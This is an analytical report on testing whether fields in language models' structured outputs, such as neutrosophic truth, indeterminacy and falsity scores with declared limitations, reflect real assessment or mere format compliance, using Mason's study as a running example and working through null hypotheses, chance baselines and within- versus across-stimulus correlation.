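# Format compliance or internal coherence in structured model outputs: the tests and their limits

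## Structured outputs and what is in dispute about them

A structured output is a language model's answer in fields that the prompt or a schema specifies. A schema is a formal description of the fields' names, their types, and which fields the answer must contain. The usual notation is JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value, as in {"confidence": 0.8}. A field can hold a number, a sentence, a yes or no, or a list of smaller objects.

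Software developers want structured answers because a program can read them. Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs* lists the problems that occur otherwise: broken syntax, missing fields and values of the wrong type. Evaluators, the people who test models, also want answers they can compare. If five models each give the same statement a score between 0 and 1, an evaluator can compare the scores in one table, which is hard to do with five paragraphs of prose.

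The fields in such tables are often consistent with each other. For instance, answers with high uncertainty scores also list serious limitations. The model may have assessed the statement and expressed that assessment in the fields, or it may only have followed the prompt, since a well-filled form looks orderly whether or not the model made an assessment. The dispute is over how to distinguish these two explanations.

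### How a model writes the fields

Almost all current language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. *Agents of Diffusion* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of an answer x, made of L tokens, to a prompt P:

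$$p(x \mid P) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, P)$$

The symbol $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens of the answer before token $i$. When the model generates the fourth field of a form, its input therefore already includes the first three. The schema normally fixes the order of the fields. OpenAI promises fields in the schema's order in *Structured Outputs*, Google promises the same from Gemini 2.5 on in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, and Anthropic puts required fields first, then optional ones.

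The order of an output can greatly affect its accuracy. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) told models to state the answer to a mathematics problem before the reasoning. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional model, fell by up to 67 percent in relative terms, while that of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, fell by at most 14 percent. Diffusion language models start from a fully masked text and first fill in the positions they are most confident about, wherever they are, so the formula above does not describe them.

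*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) provides evidence that field order sometimes matters little. The model had to produce an explanation and the passages of evidence for it, and swapping the two fields left the choice of evidence mostly unchanged. The Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in either, was 0.87 for the evidence chosen under the two orders. Order probably matters most when a later field contains working that an earlier field needs, as in arithmetic.

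Many services also enforce the format. In constrained decoding, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the software determines at each step which tokens the schema allows and sets the logits of all others to minus infinity, giving them zero probability. At the start of a numeric field, only tokens that can begin a number are allowed, but whether the number is 0.2 or 0.9 still depends on the model.

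The requested format can affect a model's answer. Anthropic adds a system prompt explaining the expected format whenever a developer supplies a schema, and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats field names as a way of instructing the model. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), the models' answers became more alike when the models were asked for JSON or XML, another format with labelled fields.

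### Mason's study

This report's running example is a study by the computer scientist Tony Mason. It began as an extension of work by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), who asked four OpenAI models to score statements using neutrosophic logic in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*. This logic gives a statement three degrees, each from 0 to 1: truth (T), indeterminacy (I) and falsity (F). The three need not sum to 1, so a moral dilemma can score high on both truth and falsity, which is impossible with ordinary probabilities. In the first data Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache released, in December 2025, the three degrees summed to more than 1 in seven of 20 answers.

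Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, put the same five statements to five models from five companies: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Medium 3.1. The statements represent five kinds of uncertainty:

- Paradox: "This sentence is false."
- Ignorance: "The number of stars in the universe is even."
- Vagueness: "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall."
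- Ethical contradiction: a sentence that calls lying to save an innocent life both right and wrong.
- Future contingency: "It will rain in New York tomorrow."

Each model answered each statement five times under every prompt. Three prompts, S1 to S3, asked for numbers only. S1 asked for independent values of T, I and F, S2 required the three values to sum to 1, and S3 asked for the probabilities of yes and no. These three prompts yielded 375 answers, of which 373 were readable.

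Under S1, Mistral's most common answer to both the paradox and the statement about the stars was T=0, I=1, F=0. Mason also found this pair of identical triples in the earlier data for GPT-4o. Yet the two statements are uncertain for different reasons. The number of stars is presumably odd or even, though nobody can find out which, while the paradox has no consistent truth value. Mason named this the Absorption problem, because indeterminacy absorbs the other two scores, and suspected that the models could tell the cases apart but had no field in which to record the difference.

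So Mason added one. The declared-loss prompt, S4, asks for T, I and F and then for at least one declared loss: something the model cannot evaluate, with a reason and a severity from 0 to 1. Five models, five statements and five repeats make 125 answers. An answer to the paradox looks like this:

```json
{
  "T": 0.0,
  "I": 1.0,
  "F": 0.0,
  "losses": [
    {"what": "Self-referential paradox resolution",
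     "why": "(invented) Either truth value implies its opposite.",
     "severity": 1.0},
    {"what": "Formal system dependency",
     "why": "(invented) Different logics treat the sentence differently.",
     "severity": 0.8},
    {"what": "Contextual grounding of 'this sentence'",
     "why": "(invented) The phrase refers only to itself.",
     "severity": 1.0}
  ]
}
```

Mason reports that Mistral gave the scores, the "what" entries and the severities. The "why" entries are invented to complete the form. Mistral gave the same three scores for the stars, but the losses concerned the impossibility of an exact count, the definition of "universe", and the meaning of "even" for infinite quantities.

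Mason compared the words in the "what" entries for the paradox with those for the stars. The Jaccard overlap was 0.066 for Mistral and below 0.10 for every model. Mason concludes that the model has the distinction but the scalar cannot express it. However, DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores did separate the two statements, so the added field was most needed for the other three models.

That is a large inference to draw from a count of words. The words in a list of difficulties depend partly on the topic, so a list about counting stars will mention stars and a list about a self-referring sentence will not. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache are more cautious about their own scores in the enlarged version of their study that answers Mason. They write that the sums reflect both the model's epistemic state (what it knows or does not know) and its compliance with the format, and that only experiments with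 varied prompts could separate the two.

### One objection, four claims

Mason anticipates the reply that the declared losses are "just instruction-following". On this reading, the model supplies scores and losses because it was prompted for them, and the apparent structure is a by-product. Mason ran four tests of this reading and holds that all four count against it.

The objection is too vague to test because the prompt asks the model to evaluate a statement, and a model follows that instruction whether it evaluates the statement carefully or fills the slots with plausible numbers. It helps to separate four claims, each stronger than the one before.

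*Format compliance* means that the model fills the requested fields in the requested way, whatever the content. A program can check this against the schema. All 300 answers that Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache collected were valid JSON. In Mason's first S4 run, 18 Mistral answers were invalid because a 500-token limit cut them off; with a 1,500-token limit, all 25 were valid. Compliant answers can still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from documents. Compliance with the schema was nearly perfect, but the best model got only 83.0 percent of values exactly right on ordinary text, and the best figure on meeting transcripts was 23.7 percent.

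*Content sensitivity* means that the values change appropriately with the stimulus, which here is the statement under assessment. We can test for it by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the statement. The I score should be high for the parity of the stars and close to zero for "2+2=4", and if it did not change, the claim of content sensitivity would fail. Judging whether a change is appropriate requires a standard from outside the model. Arithmetic provides one, but the paradox hardly does. Under S1, Claude gave the paradox T=0.5, I=1, F=0.5 in all five repeats, DeepSeek gave it 0.5 on all three scores in all five, and neither answer is plainly a mistake.

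*Field coupling* is a statistical link between two fields that remains after accounting for shared causes, such as the stimulus. To test for it, the evaluator compares repeated answers from one model to one statement. For example, when Mistral's I for tomorrow's rain is slightly higher than usual, the severity of its worst loss may be higher too. If this happens repeatedly and across statements, the fields are coupled. However, S4 places I before the losses, so the model's own I is already in its context when it generates each severity, and it may simply be matching one number to the other.

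The strongest claim is that the fields are a *report of a prior state*, an assessment present in the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) before the structured question is asked. Mason claims outright that "the epistemic assessment pre-exists the prompt format". Patterns among the fields cannot settle this alone, because every field comes after the question. An experimenter would have to record the activations after the model has read the statement but before it reads the question, then test whether they predict the later answer. Altering those activations and checking whether the answer changes accordingly would be a stronger test. Mason's runs don't allow either test, because the S4 instructions begin before the statement appears. Mason concedes that declared losses are self-reports and that independent validation, for example from token probabilities,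 would strengthen the finding.

### Correlation, confounding and repeated sampling

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. The common measure is Pearson's r. For each answer, take the distance of each quantity from its own average and multiply the two distances; then add up the products and scale the total by the spread of both quantities:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

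The result lies between −1 and 1. At 1 the points fall on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks instead of values. In the data of Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, T and I under the S1 prompt correlate at −0.82, so when a model rates a statement as more true, it tends to rate it as less indeterminate. Researchers usually report r with a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two quantities had no relation. The usual calculation of the p-value assumes that the observations are independent.

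Confounding occurs when a third factor drives both quantities, and it likely affects the −0.82 correlation between truth (T) and indeterminacy (I). The paradox and the stars have low average truth scores (0.12 and 0.16) and high indeterminacy (0.865 for both). The other three statements have truth scores from 0.45 to 0.605 and indeterminacy from 0.345 to 0.53. Those five pairs of averages alone correlate at about −0.92, so much of the link may come from which statement the model was rating. The pooled figure does not show whether T and I also move in opposite directions within a single statement. The model can also be a confounder. If one model tends to write larger numbers in every field than another, pooling their answers will produce a correlation between any two fields.

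Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times, and temperature controls how much the answers vary. Real Python explains that the software divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, that token is 2.7 times as probable as the other at temperature 1 and 4.2 times as probable at 0.7. Mason gives a temperature of 0.7 for S1 to S3 and no separate value for S4. Nobody can repeat that setting on some newer Claude models, because OpenRouter, through which Mason reached all five models, ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. Even a temperature of zero does not remove all variation. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still give different outputs, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that scores at zero varied from run to run, in one case more than at 0.6.

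Repeats show how much a model's answers vary within one cell, meaning one combination of model and statement, but they are poor substitutes for new statements. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every rerun gives the same result. More reruns then add no evidence, yet a test that treats them as independent gives ever smaller p-values. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends computing margins of error by resampling the problems, never by pooling the runs. Mason's 125 answers come from 25 cells and only five statements. Mason asks readers to treat the statistical tests as exploratory because of a related limitation, the small number of repeats in each cell.

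## What a merely compliant model would produce

An evaluator who argues that a pattern among fields is more than format compliance has to say what mere compliance would look like. Statisticians call this the null hypothesis, the explanation that a test tries to rule out. Every p-value applies to a particular null, so rejecting one null does not rule out other explanations. The phrase "just instruction-following" covers at least three nulls, which predict different data.

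### Three kinds of compliance

Two fields of the declared-loss prompt are the indeterminacy score I and the severity v of the worst loss. The probability that a model gives a particular pair of these values for the statement s is written p(I, v | s).

Under *blind compliance*, the model fills the fields without regard to content. It puts a number where the form needs a number and a phrase where the form needs a phrase, whether the statement concerns the stars or "2+2=4":

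$$p(I, v \mid s) = p(I, v)$$

A model that fills in the fields without using the statement's content will produce scores with the same spread for every statement and losses made of stock phrases that would fit any of them. If it writes high numbers throughout some answers and low numbers throughout others, I and v will still correlate, so only differences between statements are evidence against blind compliance.

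Under *uncoupled compliance*, the model reads the statement but fills each field independently of the other:

$$p(I, v \mid s) = p(I \mid s)\, p(v \mid s)$$

I and v may both be high for the statement about the stars and low for "2+2=4", so they correlate when an evaluator pools the statements. But among repeated answers to one statement, knowing I does not help predict v.

Under *informed compliance*, the model reads the statement and also knows which fields should agree because of what their names mean. Having given a high indeterminacy, it adds at least one serious limitation, since a list of trivial ones would look inconsistent:

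$$p(I, v \mid s) = p(I \mid s)\, p(v \mid I, s)$$

This equation holds for any two quantities, so no pattern in I and v alone can contradict informed compliance. Informed compliance differs from a report of a prior state in that the link comes from the meaning of the field names.

Suppose a model rates tomorrow's rain five times and gives I as 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the worst severities are 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is −0.04, close to the zero expected from uncoupled compliance. If the same severities come in the order 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, the correlation is 0.92. Uncoupled compliance would seldom produce that order, while informed compliance and a genuine assessment would both do so often.

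Mason calls the answer that the four tests should exclude "compliant-but-uncoupled". In such answers, severities would be unrelated to I, generic losses would recur across statements, tautologies (statements that are true by logic or definition) would get the same output as uncertain statements, and the content would depend on the prompt's neutrosophic wording. This description mixes two of the nulls. A model that fills its fields independently but reads the statement would still write losses about stars for the statement about stars and give low scores to a tautology.

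| Result Mason reports | Blind | Uncoupled | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses differ between statements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tautologies get low I and low severity | No | Yes | Yes |
| A plainer prompt yields the same themes for each statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| I and the worst severity correlate within a statement | Possible | No | Yes |

Three of the four results are therefore evidence only against blind compliance, which few critics would defend for current models. Only the correlation bears on uncoupled compliance, and informed compliance predicts all four results. Mason's summary describes the tests' targets fairly accurately, setting the correlation against "uncoupled compliance" and the variety of losses against "templated output". The conclusion that S4 "surfaces pre-existing epistemic assessment" also needs a test against informed compliance.

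Informed compliance is more than mere compliance. A model that gives the parity of the stars a high I and then names a fitting obstacle has assessed the statement in some sense, and an honest person would also make the two fields agree. Agreement between the fields therefore cannot settle whether the model made a genuine assessment or only complied in an informed way. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. If a genuine assessment would produce agreement 95 times in 100 and informed compliance 90 times, observing agreement multiplies the odds of genuine assessment by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. These figures are invented, but any realistic pair would be close together.

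### The declared-loss prompt, line by line

The more information the prompt gives the model about the agreement, the more strongly informed compliance predicts that agreement. Mason states that S4 requests the scores and the losses "as independent output fields" and does not instruct models to make severity correlate with indeterminacy. Mason calls the resulting coherence "unprompted". Readers can check this against the full prompt in the paper's Appendix A.

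The system message, which sets the model's role before the question, begins by casting the model as an expert in neutrosophic logic "and epistemic honesty". S1 opens the same way but omits "and epistemic honesty". Like S1, the message then describes T, I and F as independent dimensions that need not sum to 1.

The next line of the prompt, which matters most, tells the model to declare its losses: what it cannot evaluate, what limits its assessment, and "why your indeterminacy value is what it is". The losses are therefore meant to explain I. A model that answers I=0.9 has not explained that value if it lists only one loss, with severity 0.1, and a model that lists a loss with severity 1 while answering I=0 has explained an indeterminacy it did not report.

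The user message asks the model to evaluate the statement and "declare what you cannot evaluate", which presupposes that there is something it cannot evaluate. The message then defines the scores, including I, the degree to which the truth value is "unknown, undetermined, or inherently uncertain".

The prompt then connects the two fields a second time by defining the severity of a loss as "How much this affects your evaluation". The evaluation consists of T, I and F, so a severe limitation should affect those three numbers, most naturally I.

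The prompt's closing lines repeat that T, I and F are independent, then add that the model must declare at least one loss and that "Honesty about limits is required". The word "independent" occurs three times in the prompt, always describing T, I and F and never the relation between I and the losses.

Because at least one loss is required, the presence of a loss carries no information. A compliant model asked about "2+2=4" has to find some limitation, and it can satisfy both definitions by setting both the limitation's severity and I near zero. That is roughly what happened in Mason's tautology test.

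The last line is an answer template, and its field order lets the model match each severity to its own I.

The definitions of the fields imply that severity should rise with I, so Mason's statement is correct only in the narrow sense that no sentence of the prompt says so. Similarly, a clinic's form might ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, then to list its causes, how much each contributes, and why they chose that number. Patients with high scores would unsurprisingly list serious causes, and the clinic could not call that agreement unprompted.

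The wording of the definitions also suggests which measure of severity should track I. One insuperable obstacle is enough to leave a truth value undetermined, however many minor ones accompany it. A model following the definitions would therefore match I to its worst loss rather than its average loss. In Mason's results, only the worst loss still correlates with I after stimulus effects are removed.

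One part of Mason's results could have turned out differently, because the prompt doesn't hint that the paradox should bring up self-reference or that the statement about the stars should bring up the limits of observation. Those words come from the model's reading of each statement, so they are good evidence that its output depends on content. To separate uncoupled from informed compliance, an experimenter could keep both fields, delete the clause about the indeterminacy value, and define severity without reference to the evaluation. Mason's plainer prompt wouldn't work for this test because it asks for neither scores nor severities.

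### The same link as a fault: the halo effect

When people rate someone or something on several traits, their general impression tends to influence every rating, so the scores agree more than they should. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the observation to Thorndike in 1920. To avoid the effect in its main runs, the language models that grade answers against a list of criteria are given one criterion at a time.

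*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in models that score essays. The raw correlations between trait scores were high, from 0.48 to 0.79 depending on the model, but good writers tend to be good at several things, so these correlations alone are not evidence of halo. After the researchers removed what a rating model could predict, the average correlation between traits was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. They also had the models score two other sets of essays on the same traits as trained human raters. On one set, the median leftover correlation was 0.19 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37 for the models, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters.

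Leftover links between fields are thus ordinary, and in people they are often stronger. Specialists in essay scoring treat such a link as a fault because it suggests that the rater did not judge each trait separately. Mason treats a similar link as a sign of real assessment. Both readings can be partly true, since a model might form one overall impression that a statement is hard to settle and record it in both fields. In that case the model did assess the statement, but the severity copies I and is not a second measurement.

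Adding fields may make the problem worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics (lists of scoring criteria) for language models, describes "criteria entanglement", in which adding criteria to a rubric creates more ways for them to interfere with one another.

### Prompts that fix the result by arithmetic

A null is also necessary for a single number, such as the share of answers in which T, I and F sum to more than 1. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache call such a sum *hyper-truth* and take it as a sign that a model is expressing conflict or uncertainty that ordinary probabilities would hide. How often it occurs depends first on the prompt, and two of the three numeric prompts determine that frequency in advance.

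S2 prompts the model to act as a "probabilistic classifier" and divide a total of 1 among true, uncertain and false. If the model follows this instruction, the sum cannot exceed 1. In Mason's data all 125 S2 answers summed to exactly 1, so the rate of hyper-truth was 0 percent. Mason notes that this matches the original study and takes the match as evidence that the two sets of prompts are compatible, which mattered because the prompts of the first release were unpublished. The match is weak evidence, since any prompt with that constraint would give 0 percent with any model that can add and follows the instruction.

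In S3 the probabilities of yes and no must sum to 1. The researchers use them as T and F and compute I themselves, as the binary Shannon entropy, a measure of how undecided a yes-or-no forecast is:

$$I = -\left[p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right], \quad p = P_{\text{yes}}$$

The entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Since T and F add up to 1, all three add up to 1 + I, which exceeds 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1. A model that is 90 percent sure gets a sum of 1.47, and one that is 99 percent sure gets 1.08. Mason recognises this and leaves S3 out of the comparison. The correlation between T and I under S3 would be equally uninformative, because I is calculated from T.

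Only S1 leaves the sum open. Its system message says that a statement can be "simultaneously partially true AND partially false AND partially indeterminate".

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache compare S1 with S2 to find out what the sum constraint suppresses. Average indeterminacy for the stars fell from 0.865 under S1 to 0.482 under S2, but for the paradox it rose slightly, from 0.865 to 0.900. They argue that the comparison isolates the constraint's effect because both prompts ask for the same three-number output. But the prompts also assign different roles, and S1 asks for degrees while S2 asks for probabilities of exclusive categories, so some of the change for the stars may come from those differences.

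### The baseline for hyper-truth

Three sets of S1 data exist for the same five statements.

| Data | Models | Answers | Sum above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, December 2025 | Four from OpenAI | 20, one per cell | 7 (35%) |
| Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, April 2026 | The same four | 100, five per cell | 66 (66%) |
| Mason, 2026 | Five from five companies | 124, five per cell less one unreadable | 104 (84%) |

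The S1 wording that Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache published with the enlarged study matches Mason's, so the gap between 66 and 84 percent probably comes from differences between the models. The rise from 35 to 66 percent is harder to explain. The model names were the same, but the first sample was tiny and its prompts were never published, so the wording may have changed too.

Mason concludes from the 84 percent figure that hyper-truth is not peculiar to OpenAI's models, and the data do show that. But all five models received the same prompt, so the data don't rule out an effect of the prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* points out that when models act as judges, biases that come from the structure of a prompt persist even if a different model does the judging.

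In the journal version of the enlarged study, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache compare their 66 percent with a null of zero. S2 imposes that rate, but S1 lifts the constraint, so a single answer above 1 under S1 would refute the null. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether these rates are higher than a merely compliant model would produce.

The preprint offers a better comparison, with how often the sum would exceed 1 if T, I and F were random numbers between 0 and 1. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache put this at one half, though the correct figure is five sixths, and they read their 66 percent as a "systematic preference for overdetermined epistemic states".

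To see this, treat each answer as a point in a cube with sides of length 1, where T, I and F are the three coordinates. The points whose coordinates sum to 1 or less fill a pyramid in one corner, with its tips at (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Its base is a right triangle with two sides of length 1, so the base has area 1/2. The height is 1, and the volume of a pyramid is a third of base times height:

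$$P(T+I+F \le 1) = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad P(T+I+F > 1) = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 83.3\%$$

One half would be right for two scores, as in T+F > 1, or for three scores with the threshold at 1.5.

Models usually write round numbers, which changes the baseline. Suppose each score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible triples. Ten of them sum to 1 or less: the one with three zeros, three with a single 0.5, three with a single 1, and three with two 0.5s. The other 17 exceed 1, a rate of 63.0 percent. In general, if the steps have size 1/n, the rate is

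$$1 - \frac{\binom{n+3}{3}}{(n+1)^3}$$

where the binomial coefficient in the numerator counts the triples that sum to 1 or less. For steps of 0.1 there are 1,331 triples, of which 286 do not exceed 1. That leaves 1,045, or 78.5 percent.

The coarse grids give lower rates because many of their triples sum to exactly 1, and hyper-truth requires a sum greater than 1. With half steps, 6 of the 27 triples sum to exactly 1. One of them is T=0, I=1, F=0, the answer that Mistral and Llama usually gave to the paradox. So an answer of total indeterminacy doesn't count as hyper-truth, but an almost certain yes (T=1, I=0.05, F=0) does.

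Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache report a 95 percent confidence interval of 56.3 to 74.7 percent for their 66 percent figure, treating the 100 answers as independent. The whole interval lies above one half but below both 83.3 and 78.5 percent, so on those two baselines their models exceeded 1 less often than random numbers would. On the grid of half steps, 66 percent is about what chance would give. Uniform random scores would exceed 1 in about 103 of Mason's 124 answers, and 104 of the actual answers did.

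That match does not show that the models answer at random. DeepSeek gave five identical answers to the paradox, and a random answerer limited to half steps would repeat its first answer four more times only about once in 531,000 attempts. The rates also differ between models. In Mason's S1 data, every readable answer from Claude and DeepSeek totaled more than 1, compared with 80 percent for Qwen, 76 for Llama and 64 for Mistral. The average of these rates happens to be close to five sixths. A blindly compliant model also need not produce random numbers. One that always answered 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 would score 100 percent, and one that always answered 0, 1, 0 would score zero. Since a model that ignores the statement can produce any overall rate, we cannot tell from that rate whether a model read the statement.

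### Differences between statements

Comparing statements under the same prompt is more informative, because a blindly compliant model would exceed 1 at the same rate for every statement. In the 100 answers of Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, the ethical contradiction exceeded 1 in 19 of 20 cases, the rain in 14, John's height in 12, the stars in 11 and the paradox in 10. A chi-square test, which measures how far such counts depart from equal rates, gives a p-value of 0.023. Most of the departure comes from the ethical contradiction. The other four statements differ no more than chance would allow (p is about 0.61).

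The low rate for the paradox is surprising because Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache had predicted a very high one, reasoning that a paradox has grounds for both truth and falsity. They correctly predicted that the ethical sentence would have the highest rate. In Mason's data, too, that sentence exceeded 1 for every model.

Even so, it is unclear what the ethical result measures. The sentence describes the lie as right and wrong "at the same time", and the model has just read in the S1 prompt that a statement can be partly true and partly false simultaneously. The model is also assessing the whole sentence, so if it agreed that such a lie is both right and wrong, it should call the sentence true and give it a *low* falsity score. With only one sentence for each kind of uncertainty, we can't tell whether moral conflict or this particular wording raised the scores.

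Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez (2026), in *(T, I, N, F) Neutrosophic Weak and Strong Paraconsistency*, have since moved to a stricter criterion. They write that if many answers exceed 1 only when indeterminacy (or a fourth component, N) is included, this shows only that the outputs are not normalised to a fixed total. They would consider T+F > 1 substantive if it occurred on contested items and not on controls. Random numbers would give T+F > 1 half the time, or a third of the time if the values were restricted to steps of 0.5.

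*Is the Ladder Measurable?* (2026) applied the stricter criterion to 110 items and six model families. T+F exceeded 1 in 22.3 percent of answers on ethical conflicts and in 4.6 percent elsewhere, and the order was the same for all six models. This is much better evidence of content sensitivity than five statements. But the rate for ethical conflicts was not clearly higher than for logical paradoxes, and rates varied so much between items that their standard deviation was as large as their mean.

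The threshold also created some of the structure. In a third of all answers, T+F was exactly 1. None of the 176 answers to the control items exceeded 1, but this apparent separation depends on the strict threshold, since 77.8 percent of them would meet a criterion of "1 or more". A plainly true statement gets T=1 and F=0, so its sum is exactly 1.

Comparisons between statements also require the sentences around each statement to be the same. Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, looked for truth and falsity together in the activations of a small Qwen model. Most of the apparent coexistence came from the grammar of their prompt template, which raised both quantities even when the evidence in the prompt agreed. They now recommend reporting hyper-truth in activations only against a baseline from a matched template.

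## Correlations within and across stimuli

Informed compliance predicts that indeterminacy and severity will correlate across repeated answers to the same statement, while uncoupled compliance does not. A single correlation over all the answers cannot separate the two hypotheses, because it mixes differences between statements with differences between repeats. The evaluator has to calculate the correlations within and between statements separately.

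### Three ways to correlate two fields

Suppose one model assesses each of $m$ stimuli $n$ times. Let $x_{sk}$ be the I score in answer $k$ about stimulus $s$, and $y_{sk}$ the severity of the worst loss in the same answer. Let $\bar{x}_s$ be the average of $x$ for stimulus $s$, and $\bar{x}$ the average over all answers.

The *pooled correlation* ignores which stimulus an answer is about. It is Pearson's r over all $mn$ answers:

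$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,k} (x_{sk}-\bar{x})(y_{sk}-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,k} (x_{sk}-\bar{x})^2 \sum_{s,k} (y_{sk}-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The *across-stimulus correlation* uses only the averages, so it has one pair of numbers per stimulus:

$$r_A = \frac{\sum_{s} (\bar{x}_s-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_s-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s} (\bar{x}_s-\bar{x})^2 \sum_{s} (\bar{y}_s-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The *within-stimulus correlation* uses only what is left after subtracting those averages:

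$$r_W = \frac{\sum_{s,k} (x_{sk}-\bar{x}_s)(y_{sk}-\bar{y}_s)}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,k} (x_{sk}-\bar{x}_s)^2 \sum_{s,k} (y_{sk}-\bar{y}_s)^2}}$$

If several models answer, deviations from a stimulus's average still include differences between the models, so the evaluator should instead subtract each model's own average for that stimulus.

Neuroscientists have long made the same distinction. They present each stimulus many times and record how two neurons respond. The signal correlation is the correlation between the neurons' average responses to the various stimuli, which *Encoding of Naturalistic Stimuli by Local Field Potential Spectra* attributes entirely to the stimuli each neuron prefers. The noise correlation is the correlation between their fluctuations around those averages, and it excludes any effect of seeing the same stimulus. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete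 channels* calculates it as in the last formula. The researchers showed 72 kinds of moving stripes, subtracted each neuron's average response to each kind, and correlated the remainders over all trials.

### Splitting the covariance

The pooled correlation is a blend of the other two. To see how they combine, write each answer's distance from the overall average as two steps, one from the overall average to the stimulus's average and one from there to the answer:

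$$x_{sk}-\bar{x} = (\bar{x}_s-\bar{x}) + (x_{sk}-\bar{x}_s)$$

Do the same for $y$ and multiply the two expressions. This gives four products. Two of them pair a between-stimulus step in one field with a within-stimulus step in the other, and these cancel in the sum, since the within-stimulus steps for any stimulus add up to zero. The rest is

$$\sum_{s,k} (x_{sk}-\bar{x})(y_{sk}-\bar{y}) = n\sum_{s} (\bar{x}_s-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_s-\bar{y}) + \sum_{s,k} (x_{sk}-\bar{x}_s)(y_{sk}-\bar{y}_s)$$

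Dividing by the number of answers turns the left side into the total covariance, which is the average product of two deviations. The total covariance equals a between-stimulus covariance plus a within-stimulus covariance.

Correlations don't simply add up in this way, because each has its own scale. Let $\eta_x^2$ be the share of the variance of $x$ that lies between stimuli, and $\eta_y^2$ the same share for $y$. Then

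$$r = \eta_x \eta_y \, r_A + \sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)} \; r_W$$

The sociologist Robinson published a rearranged version of this equation in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). The equation implies that when stimuli differ a lot and repeats hardly at all, the within-stimulus correlation has almost no influence on the pooled correlation.

In an invented example, a model assesses three stimuli four times each, and each answer has two numeric fields. Both fields average 0.1 for the first stimulus, 0.5 for the second and 0.9 for the third. Each value is 0.05 above or below its average, and the four answers about each stimulus cover all four combinations. The answers about the second stimulus are therefore (0.55, 0.55), (0.55, 0.45), (0.45, 0.55) and (0.45, 0.45). Among these answers, knowing that the first field is high does not help to predict the second.

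The between-stimulus products sum to 4 × (0.4² + 0 + 0.4²) = 1.28, and the within-stimulus products sum to zero. Each field's squared deviations total 1.28 between stimuli and 12 × 0.05² = 0.03 within them, so the pooled correlation is 1.28/1.31, or about 0.98. The usual test on twelve answers gives a p-value of about 5 in 100 million, even though the two fields are unrelated within every stimulus.

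Now suppose the fields always deviate in opposite directions, so two of the middle answers are (0.55, 0.45) and two are (0.45, 0.55). The within-stimulus products then total −0.03.

| Deviations among repeats | Across-stimulus | Within-stimulus | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Always in opposite directions | 1 | −1 | 0.95 |
| Always in the same direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

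The within-stimulus correlation varies across its whole range while the pooled correlation changes by less than 0.05. An evaluator who saw only the pooled figure of 0.95 would probably infer that the two fields rise together, even though one always falls as the other rises among repeats of the same stimulus.

Pooled and within-subject correlations can differ sharply in real data. In *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations*, Bland and Altman (1995) analysed 47 paired measurements of acidity inside the wall of an organ and carbon dioxide in the blood, taken from eight subjects. The pooled correlation was −0.07, which looks like no relation, but the correlation within subjects was −0.51. Pooling hid the relation because the subjects differed from one another for other reasons.

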